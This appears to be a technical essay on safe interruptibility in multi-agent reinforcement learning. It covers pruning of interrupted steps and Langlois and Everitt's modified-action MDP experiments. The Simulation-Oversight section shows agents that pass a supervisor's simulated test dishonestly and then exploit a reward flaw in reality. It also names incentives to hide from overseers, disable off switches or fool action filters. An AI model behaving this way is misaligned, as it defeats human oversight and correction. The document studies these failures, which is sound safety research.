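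*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which cites the work on dynamic safe interruptibility, comes closer to Adam's problem. It proposes that people should be able to intervene at every stage of a system's development, even as the agents come to depend on one another in new ways. In its example, a group of agents manages deliveries, and every update to the group must leave an authorised way to stop deliveries into a closed region. For the two cars, this would mean checking after each update that Adam can still brake safely. Dynamic safe interruptibility includes no such check. If Bob's car began to follow too closely for a reason unrelated to interruptions, Adam would be just as afraid to brake, but both of the definition's conditions could still hold.

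## A two-player coordination game: learners that see only their own actions

Joint action learners cope with interruptions, but their tables grow too quickly for large groups. Many practical systems use independent learners instead, which keep values only for their own actions.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguished the two kinds of learner. An independent learner runs ordinary Q-learning as if no other agent existed. When another agent's behaviour changes its reward, it cannot distinguish the change from chance. El Mhamdi and colleagues used a very small game to prove that interruptions can distort what such agents learn.

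### The game

Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1 at the same time. Both earn a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. The game has a single state and a discount factor of 0, so a Q-value estimates an action's average reward. Operators press both agents' buttons on every step. An interruption forces the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1, and takes effect with probability θ for each agent separately.

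Without interruptions, independent learners handle this kind of game well. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials of a version that gave a reward of 10 for matching actions. The agents soon learned to coordinate, settling on one matching pair in about half of the trials and on the other in the rest. Joint action learners did only somewhat better.

Now suppose that the second agent currently prefers action 1, and that the first agent plays 0. The first agent earns the reward only if the second also plays 0. For that to happen, the second agent has to escape interruption, which has probability 1 − θ. It also has to explore, with probability ε, and its random choice has to fall on 0 and not 1, with probability 1/2. The first agent's chance of a reward is therefore

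(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.05 when θ = 0 and 0.005 when θ = 0.9. Suppose the first agent has a learning rate of 0.1 and an entry of 0.2 for action 0. A match raises the entry to 0.28 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.18. The tables, the state and the agent's own action are the same in both cases, yet a rise is ten times as likely without interruptions as with θ = 0.9. This violates the update condition of dynamic safe interruptibility, which proves the theorem that independent Q-learners can fail the definition even though Q-learning is a neutral rule and the agents explore enough.

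The proof needs only this one case, in which interruptions do little damage. The first agent should prefer action 1 anyway, and interruptions merely widen the gap. They do more harm if the second agent prefers action 0:

| θ | Value of action 0 to the first agent if the second prefers 1 | Value of action 0 to the first agent if the second prefers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
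| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |

The value of action 1 is 1 minus the value in the table. In the last column, the first agent's preference flips once θ exceeds about 0.47.

At θ = 0.9, the second agent plays 1 at least 90% of the time whatever it prefers, so the first agent learns to prefer 1. The first agent likewise plays 0 at least 90% of the time, so the second learns to prefer 0. If the operators then stop intervening, the first agent plays 1, the second plays 0, and they earn almost nothing until they relearn. Uninterrupted agents would never settle on these preferences, because either could gain by switching. Dynamic safe interruptibility was meant to exclude such equilibria.

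### Why off-policy learning does not help

Q-learning is off-policy only with respect to the learner's own actions, so it is protected only against an operator forcing the learner's next action. This protection has no effect in the coordination game, because a discount factor of 0 removes the last term of the update. Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa then all follow the same rule, which moves the entry a little towards the reward just received. The interruptions affect that reward, and none of the three algorithms corrects for this.

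The argument for a single agent relied on interruptions leaving the environment unchanged. But an independent learner's environment includes the other agent, so interrupting that agent changes the environment. The learner then correctly estimates what its actions earn alongside a partner who is often under the operator's control, just as the warehouse robot made a correct estimate about going outside in the rain.

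An agent's own interruptions don't cause this problem. When an operator forces the first agent to play 0, the agent gets another accurate sample of the reward for playing 0 against its current partner.

Even without interruptions, each independent learner's values are affected by how the others behave. Claus and Boutilier note that each learns in a nonstationary environment, one whose rules change over time, so its Q-values may not converge. In another of their games, each agent has three actions. The agents get 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, but get a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. With a penalty of 100, an agent whose partner is still choosing at random averages (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 from the first or third action. Both agents therefore almost always settle on the middle action, which is safe but has a lower reward. The partner's exploration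 causes this distortion, which fades with time, unlike the distortion from interruptions.

### Pruning interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this problem by sending all the agents a signal at the end of each step, before any of them updates its table. The signal indicates whether an interruption took effect anywhere in the system. If one did, every agent discards the step. The researchers call this pruning. In the EPFL statement, El Mhamdi described it as adding "forgetting" mechanisms that delete bits of a machine's memory.

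The signal marks only interruptions that took effect, so if an operator presses a button but the agent keeps following its own policy, that step stays in the data.

In the coordination game at θ = 0.9, both agents go uninterrupted on 1% of steps, so about 100 of every 10,000 steps remain. On those steps the second agent follows its own policy, so if it prefers action 1, it plays action 0 on about 5 of them. The first agent's chance of a reward from action 0 is therefore 0.05, the same as without interruptions. At θ = 0.99, only about one step in 10,000 remains, but the probability is still 0.05.

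The general proof rests on a lemma about how often each outcome occurs in the pruned data. Let x be the state, u the agent's own action, y the next state, r the reward and Q the agents' tables. Write Θ = 0 for a step on which no interruption took effect. The argument is as follows:

1. Among the surviving steps with state x and own action u, the outcome (y, r) has probability P(y, r, Θ = 0 | x, u, Q), divided by the sum of this expression over all possible outcomes.
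2. That sum is P(Θ = 0 | x, u, Q), because some outcome always occurs. The ratio is therefore P(y, r | x, u, Q, Θ = 0).
3. If Θ = 0, every agent has followed its own policy. The other agents' actions then have the same probabilities as in a system without interruptions.
4. The environment produces y and r from the state and the joint action alone, whoever chose that action. The outcomes therefore also have the same probabilities as without interruptions, and θ drops out.

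The second step of the proof holds in the published version because it only adds up the probabilities of all outcomes. A reviewer of the paper had thought the proof dropped a condition on the joint action at this step.

The theorem then follows much as it did for joint action learners. Independent learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they prune, use a neutral rule and have exploration rates compatible with interruptions. Pruning does not violate the exploration condition, because the earlier exploration proof used only the steps on which no agent was interrupted.

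Pruning gives independent learners the kind of experience they would have had without interruptions, so they learn no better or worse than they otherwise would. In the game with the penalty of 100, they would still settle on the middle action.

### An example in which deletion misleads

Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote against deleting interrupted episodes and pointed to a small example. El Mhamdi and colleagues also cite this example as a clear illustration of the danger.

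The agent starts in state s₀ and chooses between actions a and b. Action b leads to a state worth 1/2. Action a leads to s₁, from which the agent moves to s₃ or s₄, whatever it does. State s₁ is worth 1/3 on average, which corresponds to an even chance of earning nothing in s₃ or 2/3 in s₄. Discounted by one step, b is worth γ/2 and a is worth γ/3, so the agent should choose b.

An operator now interrupts the agent every time it enters s₃, and the designers delete the whole episode from its data. In all the remaining episodes that pass through s₁, the agent went on to s₄, so s₁ appears to be worth 2/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimates change as follows:

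| Data | Action a | Action b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes, no interruptions | 0.30 | 0.45 | b |
| Interrupted episodes deleted | 0.60 | 0.45 | a |

The agent now chooses a, which takes it to s₃ half the time and so leads to more interruptions. It does this because every episode that turned out badly is missing from its data, not because it prefers being stopped.

Interrupting only some of the visits to s₃ does not solve the problem. If the operator interrupts a share p of them, the estimated value of s₁ from the remaining data is (2/3)/(2 − p). This exceeds 1/2 when p > 2/3, so the agent then prefers a, however long it learns. At p = 0.9, for instance, the estimate is 0.61.

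Deleting episodes would work better for the warehouse robot. Carrying a box in earns 1 whenever nobody intervenes, with or without rain, so deleting the rainy trips leaves the correct average. Deletion causes a bias in the example because the episodes through s₃ would have earned less than the others even without interruptions.

### Which steps an agent can safely discard

The lemma and the example are both correct because they describe different kinds of deletion. In the example, deletion depends on what happened after the agent chose a. In the lemma, the interruption is decided before the agents act and is independent of the result of their actions.

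Experiments on people can have the same problem. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains that social scientists often distort their estimates of a treatment's effect by conditioning on something the treatment could have changed. If a drug makes some patients too ill to attend the final examination, dropping those patients makes the drug look safer than it is. Action a corresponds to the drug, and arriving in s₃ corresponds to missing the examination.

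The example's interruption satisfies the lemma's requirement in s₃ itself, since the operator responds to the agent's presence there, not to its next action. The bias comes from deleting the whole episode, including the earlier move from s₁ to s₃. Pruning would discard only the step that starts in s₃. The agent would keep the move from s₁ and learn the value of s₃ from the visits on which the interruption did not take effect. Q-learning would then arrive at 0.30 for action a.

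El Mhamdi and colleagues discuss this danger in their appendix. If interruptions were unrestricted, someone could use them to remove every transition into a particular state, and the agent would learn that the state was unreachable. Their model rules this out, but real interventions can break its assumptions in at least two ways.

One is that the safety system may respond to the action an agent is about to take. *DESTA* (2021) describes such a system, in which a Task Agent pursues the reward and a Safety Agent learns when to take over. Another policy receives a proposed action from each agent and switches to the Safety Agent's action if the Task Agent's could cause a violation now or later.

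Pruning would distort the first agent's data in the coordination game if an overseer of this type watched the second agent and overrode 99% of its attempts to play 1. A second agent that prefers 1 attempts it on 95% of steps, but it would play an uninterrupted 1 on only 0.95% of all steps and an uninterrupted 0 on 5%. In the steps left after pruning, it would appear to play 0 84% of the time, although its policy chooses 0 only 5% of the time. The third step of the proof fails here because the second agent's remaining actions are no longer a fair sample of its policy.

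The other way is that the operator may know something that the agent's state leaves out. Suppose the road is icy 20% of the time but the car cannot detect ice. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry road and −2 on ice, an average of 0.4, while driving slowly always earns 0.5. If a passenger brakes on 90% of icy steps and never on dry ones, almost all the remaining data on fast driving come from dry roads. Their average reward is 0.93, so the car learns to drive fast.

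The model excludes this case because it assumes a fully observed state. But El Mhamdi and colleagues say the purpose of interruptions is to let users respond to situations that the model does not include, and an operator's most valuable interventions may be responses to such situations. Joint action learners and single Q-learning agents have the same weakness because, although they discard nothing, they too experience fast driving on ice only when nobody intervenes.

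### Correcting the data without deleting it

Another possible remedy is reweighting, which would make rare uninterrupted episodes count for more, in proportion to how much the interruptions have reduced their frequency. Armstrong examined this in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* for a single agent that learns from the total reward of each episode. Each episode's weight is the probability of its actions under the policy of interest divided by their probability under the policy the agent followed.

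He proved that the method can fail even if the agent experiences every possible episode infinitely often. In his counterexample, the agent's own policy chooses evenly between an action with a reward of −1 and one with a reward of −3, so the correct value is −2. In episode n, an interruption policy forces the worse action with probability 1 − 1/(n log n).

By episode 1,000, an episode with the better action is very rare and has a weight of about 6,900, while a thousand episodes with the worse action have a combined weight of about 500. If the better action first occurs then, that one episode outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight gives an estimate of about −1.1, and dividing it by the number of episodes gives about −8.4. Such jumps never stop, so neither estimate converges to −2.

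Armstrong also proved that both versions converge if θ rises as slowly as 1 − 1/log n, provided that the agent's own policy has some chance of reaching every pair of state and action. A single uninterrupted choice in episode 1,000 then has a weight of only about 7. The guarantee also requires interruptions at different points of an episode to be independent. In another of his examples, an agent can collect a reward in each of two states, and an interruption always prevents it from collecting exactly one of them. The probability of interruption in each state is only 0.5, but the agent never experiences an episode in which it collects both rewards, so no weighting can correct for the missing episodes.

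One of the paper's reviewers asked whether learning a model of the interruptions, including θ, would help groups of agents. It could help in the coordination game. When the second agent prefers 0 and θ = 0.9, the first agent finds that action 0 succeeds on 9.5% of steps. The second agent's forced actions never match 0, so dividing by 1 − θ gives the correct value, 0.95. But small errors in θ matter more as θ approaches 1. Here, an agent that mistakenly estimated θ as 0.92 would get 1.19, which is more than any action in the game can earn.

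### The signal and the lost data

El Mhamdi and colleagues consider the interruption signal realistic because agents already receive a reward and a new state at every step and could receive the signal the same way. Sending it takes less information than sending every agent's action. But the signal has to cover the whole system, and designers often choose independent learners because the agents cannot observe or communicate with each other.

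A brake light could be enough of a signal for joint action learners, but not for independent learners. Independent learners must know whether Adam or his car's software braked, and only his car can report that.

A few missed interruptions can undo the repair. Suppose that the second agent prefers 0 and the signal misses one in twenty of its interruptions. The first agent's value for action 0 should be 0.95, but it is 0.66 at θ = 0.9. At θ = 0.99 it falls to 0.16, because missed interruptions then outnumber uninterrupted steps almost five to one. At any fixed nonzero miss rate, missed interruptions eventually dominate the data as θ approaches 1.

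Even with a perfect signal, pruning discards a step for everyone if it affects anyone. If interruptions are independent and each agent has the same probability p of one, the share of steps that survive in a group of m agents is (1 − p)ᵐ:

| Number of agents | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 25% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | practically none |

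If operators interrupt each of 20 agents 10% of the time, the group keeps about 12% of steps, so it needs roughly eight times as much experience to collect the same amount of data. The agents also keep the least data about dangerous situations, because operators intervene most in them.

The amount of usable data also depends on whether the agents are interrupted at the same time. If a single emergency stop halts all 20 agents on 10% of steps, 90% of the data remains. But when two operators take turns so that one of two agents is always under human control, no data is left, even though each agent acts freely half of the time.

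One of the reviewers called pruning "overly strong", and it does discard more steps than it needs to. An agent's own interruptions don't distort its values, so it only needs to discard the steps on which another agent was interrupted. The proof still works with this narrower rule, but the signal then has to indicate which agents were interrupted. With a single agent, the rule discards nothing, which agrees with the 2016 result for Q-learning.

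The narrower rule helps a lot in the two-player game. Suppose that θ = 0.9 and both agents prefer action 1. The first agent's data then contain a rewarded play of action 0 about once in 220 steps, compared with once in 40,000 under full pruning, because the operator keeps forcing the first agent to try that action. In a group of 20 with p = 10%, however, the narrower rule raises the share of data kept only from 12% to 13.5%. Larger groups would keep more data if each agent ignored interruptions to distant agents and kept the data from those steps. For example, if only four other cars are close enough to affect a car's reward and the state it observes, that car can keep 66% of its data.

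Pruning is also poorly suited to interruptions that are themselves advice, since the interrupted steps then contain something the agent ought to learn. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) applies interruptibility to language agents that solve problems together, where an intervention is a remark from another agent. Each agent has to judge whether a remark helps or hinders the group's shared understanding, so it cannot ignore them all. The proposed training method regularises each agent against a counterfactual policy, penalising it for departing too far from how it would act under different circumstances. This is meant to teach the agent to respond to good interventions, which it would never learn if it discarded every interrupted step.

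## An overseer that tests the agent in simulation: how four learning objectives treat overridden actions

So far, operators have mostly reacted to the situation an agent is in. Adam brakes because his car is going fast and has room behind it, whatever the car was about to do. Other safeguards react to the agent's choices. A filter can block a dangerous command before it reaches the motors, and an overseer can test an agent's whole policy before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt built a model that covers such safeguards and used it to work out which learning algorithms would lead an agent to try to get around them.

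### Chosen and executed actions

The model is called a modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP. It takes an ordinary Markov decision process and adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s if its policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy. The distribution of actions that the agent actually executes is the empirical policy:

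π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

If nothing interferes with the agent, the two policies are identical.

For example, suppose a robot's policy in some state is to go forward with probability 0.5, left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.2, but a safety constraint forbids going forward there. P_A can enforce the constraint by setting the probability of going forward to 0 and scaling up the others, so the robot goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.

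The 2016 interruption scheme fits the same form, with P_A as its mixture of the interruption policy and the agent's own policy. In both cases, P_A depends only on the policy's choice in the current state. In general, P_A can depend on the whole policy, so what happens to the agent in one state may depend on what it would do in another. If the policy is a neural network, P_A can describe a supervisor who tries to interpret the network's internal activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

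The modification can be unintentional. The model also covers a robot with a faulty actuator, random exploration, errors that engineers introduce when they compress a policy to fit limited hardware, and damage that an agent does to itself.

Langlois and Everitt present the MAMDP as a generalisation of Orseau and Armstrong's framework. It is more general in the kinds of override it allows, but narrower in two other respects. P_A is fixed over time, whereas θ must rise to 1 under the 2016 definition. P_A also depends on the current state, whereas the 2016 initiation function can depend on the entire history.

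### The Simulation-Oversight environment

Langlois and Everitt designed a small problem to compare learning algorithms. An agent performs a task either in simulation or in reality, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward function in both.

Each episode begins in a state called Choice, where the agent picks Real or Sim. The environment sends it to the state it picked 90% of the time and to the other state 10% of the time, which ensures that it gains experience of both. The agent then completes the task, exploits the flaw or aborts, and the episode ends with one of these rewards:

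| State | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

The agent can also abort in Choice, again for −3.

Whenever the agent enters Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. Otherwise the agent acts freely. So if the policy exploits in Sim with probability p, the supervisor overrides the agent in Real with probability p, regardless of what the agent was going to do there. The supervisor never intervenes in Choice or Sim.

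The supervisor wants the agent to choose Real and complete the task in both states. This honest policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms on this problem in 100 independent runs of ten million steps. Langlois published the code as *MAMDP Experiments*. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy, which chose the actions below with more than 99% probability once exploration was switched off. The returns follow from the probabilities and rewards given above.

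| Learner | In Choice | In Sim | In Real | Return with the supervisor | Return without the supervisor | Episodes with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0% |
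| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0% |

None of the algorithms learns the honest policy. They all try to exploit the flaw in Real, where doing so gives a reward of 3 instead of 2, but they respond to the supervisor in three different ways.

Langlois and Everitt describe these responses in terms of two incentives. A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer towards states where overrides restrict the agent less, for instance by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid an override in the current step, for instance by choosing actions that do not trigger a constraint or by looking harmless to whoever inspects the policy. They mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that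 fooled a trained action filter.

### Maximising the reward actually received

The most direct objective is to look for the policy with the highest expected return:

π = argmax over π of E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π ]

The rewards here are those the agent receives after any overrides. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many slightly different policies, measuring the total reward of each and moving towards the ones that did better. They don't use states, transitions or Q-values to judge a policy. The version in the experiment, UH-CMA-ES, was developed for problems where these measurements are noisy.

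Langlois and Everitt's first proposition, which follows directly from the definitions, is that a policy satisfies this objective if and only if it is optimal for the MAMDP, overrides included. An algorithm of this type will therefore use any available means to avoid overrides that reduce its total reward, so it has both adversarial incentives.

In Simulation-Oversight, the best means is to behave well in the simulation. If the agent chooses Real and tries to exploit the flaw there, its expected return is

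0.9 × [3(1 − p) − 3p] + 0.1 × p = 2.7 − 5.3p

This is highest when p = 0, meaning the agent never exploits the flaw in Sim. It gives up a reward of 1 on the rare occasions it ends up in Sim, but the supervisor then finds nothing wrong during the test, and the agent can exploit the flaw in reality. If it chooses Sim instead, the return is 0.3 + 0.3p, which is at most 0.6.

Langlois and Everitt liken this result to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates until it can safely stop. The search moved towards policies that collected more reward, and the policy that collected the most happens to be deceptive. The agent did not need to understand the supervisor or form a plan for this to happen.

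An agent that always chooses Sim and always exploits the flaw cannot improve its return through any small change to its policy, so a local search method such as UH-CMA-ES can get stuck there. UH-CMA-ES did not get stuck in any of the 100 runs, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than the other algorithms to find the best policy.

### Bellman optimality

Q-learning aims to satisfy a pair of equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

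Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, ·) ]

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

The average is over the next state s′. Solving these equations leads to the same policies as maximising reward in an ordinary Markov decision process, but it can lead to different ones in a MAMDP because P_A does not appear in either equation.

The second proposition is that a table and a policy satisfy the equations if and only if they are optimal for the underlying Markov decision process without overrides. The proof is just the observation that the equations are the same as those for that process. Langlois and Everitt still consider the proposition one of their more significant results, because it extends the 2016 finding about Q-learning to overrides that depend on the policy in any way. Bellman optimality gives an algorithm neither an adversarial state incentive nor an adversarial policy incentive.

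In Simulation-Oversight, the Q-value of exploiting the flaw is 3 in Real and 1 in Sim, so the Q-value of choosing Real is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and that of choosing Sim is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The agent therefore chooses Real, where the supervisor always forces it to abort, and receives an average reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Its estimate stays at 2.8 however often this happens, because each reward of −3 is attributed to the executed action, Abort.

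Training therefore lowered the agent's return. At the start, its estimates were all equal, and the software broke ties in a fixed order that happened to produce the honest policy, with a return near 2. The agent then learned that exploiting the flaw earned more reward than completing the task. Once it preferred to exploit the flaw in Sim as well, the supervisor began to intervene and the return fell to nearly −3. Both versions of Sarsa also started from the honest policy because of how ties were broken, and their returns fell too.

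This indifference is a drawback when the agent ought to avoid the modification. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores overrides will also fail to notice and avoid damage to itself, because it values each state as though its body will always do what its policy specifies.

### Two ways to extend Sarsa

Sarsa uses a different equation, which gives the value of following a particular policy π:

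Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the next action under π

In an ordinary Markov decision process, π is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest value in this table. But in a MAMDP, "the next action under π" could mean either the action that the agent's policy selects in s′ or the action that the agent executes there.

Taking the selected action gives the virtual policy value objective:

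Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

P_A does not appear in this objective either. By the third proposition, the objective has the same solutions as Bellman optimality, so it also allows neither adversarial incentive. Its algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, generalises Safe Sarsa. In the experiment, Virtual Sarsa learned exactly what Q-learning learned.

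Taking the executed action gives the empirical policy value objective:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from P_A(· | π, s′)

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

The fourth proposition concerns only the first of these two equations. For any fixed policy π, the solution of that equation is the table of the empirical policy π̇'s values in the underlying process, so Q(s, a) correctly predicts the return if the agent executes a in s and the overrides apply from then on.

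These predictions are accurate, but the agent uses them as though any action it chose would be executed. The objective therefore accounts for overrides in later steps but ignores them in the current one. This gives the agent an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

Empirical Sarsa, the algorithm for this objective, behaves accordingly. Executing Exploit is worth more than executing Complete in both Sim and Real, so the agent prefers it in both. In Choice, its estimate for Real takes the coming override into account and is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Its estimate for Sim is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so it stays in the simulation. It could earn more by behaving well in Sim, but to discover this it would have to connect its choice in Sim with the supervisor's reaction in Real. It doesn't make this connection because its value for Exploit in Sim includes only the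 reward of 1 it receives as the episode ends.

### The learning target matters more than the on-policy label

Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier observed that Sarsa responds to overrides while Q-learning ignores them, and suggested that this was because Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. Langlois and Everitt argue that this distinction does not predict how an algorithm will respond. They class Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it learns to ignore overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they respond to overrides in two other ways.

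The argument depends partly on what "on-policy" means. Rawat defines an on-policy method as one that evaluates the policy that generates its data. When something modifies the agent's actions, the empirical policy generates the data, but Virtual Sarsa evaluates a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is therefore off-policy under this definition, and the original explanation seems to fit all four algorithms after all.

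Even so, the explanation fails in general. An agent could learn from another robot's recorded experience and, for each update, query the supervisor's software for the action the supervisor would allow it to execute next. It would then use the value of that action in the update. This agent is off-policy under either definition, since another robot generated its data. But it pursues the empirical policy value objective, so it would avoid Real for the same reason as Empirical Sarsa. Off-policy learning therefore leads to indifference only if the agent evaluates a policy without overrides.

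The label also does not distinguish Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies, although the difference would matter a great deal to a supervisor. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervised state, while evolution strategies produce an agent that enters it after passing the test dishonestly. Predicting which will happen requires knowing what the algorithm is optimising.

### Low returns that reveal a flaw

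Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are the worst of the four algorithms when judged by reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest they are arguably still the best choice, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer.

With either algorithm, the supervisor sees the agent exploit the flaw in practically every simulation and has to stop it in 90% of episodes, both clear signs that the reward function is wrong. With evolution strategies, every simulation looks fine and the supervisor never intervenes. The only warning is the agent's average return of 2.7, which supervisors would find odd only if they knew that the agent can get at most 1.8 without exploiting the flaw.

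The argument assumes that a supervisor is watching and will repair the reward. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa would still exploit the reward's flaw in reality as soon as the supervisor left, and would earn 2.8, slightly more than the deceptive agent. Until someone corrects the reward function, they also do no useful work, because almost every attempt at the real task ends in a forced abort.

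Orseau and Armstrong avoided this difficulty by assuming that the reward function is correct. An agent that learns the best uninterrupted behaviour is then exactly what its owner wants. If the reward function is flawed, the same guarantee means that interruptions will teach the agent neither to stop exploiting the flaw nor to hide what it is doing.

Langlois and Everitt designed the experiment, which has only three states, to bring out the differences between the algorithms. The results all confirm that the algorithms behave as the propositions predict. The results do not show how often such deception would arise in large systems, where a search may never find the deceptive policy or may find other ways to get past the supervisor.

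### When the algorithms reach their objectives

The propositions describe the solutions of equations. Whether an algorithm reaches those solutions is a separate matter, which Langlois and Everitt address with a general convergence theorem. It concerns any algorithm that keeps a table and updates it as Sarsa does, except that the next action a′ in the update comes from some selection rule Λₜ that may depend on the current table. Earlier theorems of this kind required the rule to approach greedy selection. Langlois and Everitt allow it to approach any rule Λ. According to their theorem, the table converges with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and three conditions hold:

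1. Λₜ approaches Λ uniformly, that is, at a common rate for all states and tables.
2. The learning rates meet the same requirements as in the 2016 theorems. This is possible only if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.
3. There is a table that satisfies the corresponding equation, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ chosen by Λ.

For Q-learning, Λ is greedy selection from the start. For Virtual Sarsa, Λₜ is the agent's policy, which becomes greedy as exploration fades. For Empirical Sarsa, Λₜ is the agent's policy after P_A has modified it. A solution always exists for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, so both converge to the optimal values of the underlying process if they explore enough.

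The second condition is harder to meet here because it concerns executed actions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an ε-greedy agent tries each of three actions with a probability of at least ε/3 on every visit to a state. In Simulation-Oversight, once the agent prefers to exploit the flaw everywhere, it completes the task in Real only if it chooses something other than Exploit in the supervisor's simulation, which has probability 2ε/3, and then picks Complete at random in Real, which has probability ε/3. The combined probability is 2ε²/9, or about once in 450 visits at the experiment's exploration rate of ε = 0.1.

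If ε falls as 1/n, where n is the number of visits, the probabilities of ε/3 add up to infinity, but those of 2ε²/9 add up to a finite number. This schedule therefore gives enough exploration without the supervisor but not with it. A slower schedule such as 1/√n would work. Langlois and Everitt kept ε constant, although their theorem for Virtual Sarsa requires it to fall to zero. They report that using a constant ε makes no difference to the final policies in the environments they tested.

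No exploration schedule helps if a rule forbids an action absolutely. The agent never executes the action, so its Q-value stays at whatever the programmer initially set. If that value is high, a Q-learning agent will keep choosing the forbidden action and will overrate every state where that action seems available. Orseau and Armstrong derived schedules under which an interrupted agent still explores enough. Langlois and Everitt allow a much wider range of overrides, but they assume enough exploration.

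### An objective with no solution

Empirical Sarsa has a further problem because the third condition can fail. In the empirical policy value objective, the values depend on the policy through P_A, and the policy depends on the values. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no value table and policy satisfy both dependencies at once.

The example has one state and three actions, with γ = 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2 respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override occurs only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, in which case the agent executes action 2 instead.

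A policy that satisfies the objective can never choose action 2, which is always worth less than action 1. So suppose it chooses action 3 with probability α and action 1 otherwise. If α is below 1, there is no override, and the value Q₃ of action 3 satisfies

Q₃ = 1 + 0.9 × [ 2(1 − α) + α Q₃ ]

which gives

Q₃ = (2.8 − 1.8α) / (1 − 0.9α)

This value is 2.8 at α = 0 and about 3.5 at α = 0.5, and it approaches 10 as α approaches 1. It is always above 2, so the agent should choose action 3 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption that α is below 1.

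If α = 1, the override takes effect. Executing action 3 once and then being forced into action 2 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Action 1 is then the best action, which contradicts the assumption that the agent always chooses action 3. No value of α works, so the objective has no solution.

Langlois and Everitt reach the same conclusion, but two details in their published proof are wrong. They give the value of action 3 as 1/(1 − α) + 1.8, which is correct only at α = 0 and grows without limit as α approaches 1, although no policy in this problem can earn more than 10. They also call action 2 the best action at α = 1, but it is the worst.

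Training might not reveal the problem. An agent that explores even slightly never chooses action 3 with certainty, so the override never occurs during learning, and Empirical Sarsa would come to value action 3 at nearly 10. If someone then switched exploration off, the override would take effect on the first step and the agent would earn −2. The first condition of the convergence theorem also fails here, because the executed actions change abruptly when exploration reaches zero. Simulation-Oversight avoids this abrupt change because its probability of an override changes smoothly with the policy.

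The empirical policy value objective can also have more than one solution. Suppose a robot can either sort boxes, which earns 0.5 and ends the episode, or go to the loading dock. At the dock, unloading earns 1 and waiting earns 0. A supervisor distrusts robots without experience of the dock, so it forces the robot to wait there if the robot's policy is to sort boxes. With γ = 0.9, a robot whose policy is to go to the dock values that choice at 0.9, so it keeps going. A robot whose policy is to sort boxes values the dock at 0, so it keeps sorting. Both policies satisfy the objective.

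This contradicts the convergence theorem's claim that any solution is unique. The uniqueness proof works when a′ is the greedy action, so the results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are unaffected, and both would value the dock at 0.9. In such cases, the outcome of Empirical Sarsa may depend on where learning starts. Langlois and Everitt do not give a general condition for when the empirical objective has a solution.

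### The override in a causal diagram

Langlois and Everitt also express their results in influence diagrams, which show the variables in a decision problem as nodes and the direct effects between them as arrows. Theirs have nodes for the policy, the override function P_A, and the state, action and reward at each step. An arrow from P_A to the policy shows that training under different overrides may lead to different policies. Each diagram represents the problem that an algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the environment it learns in.

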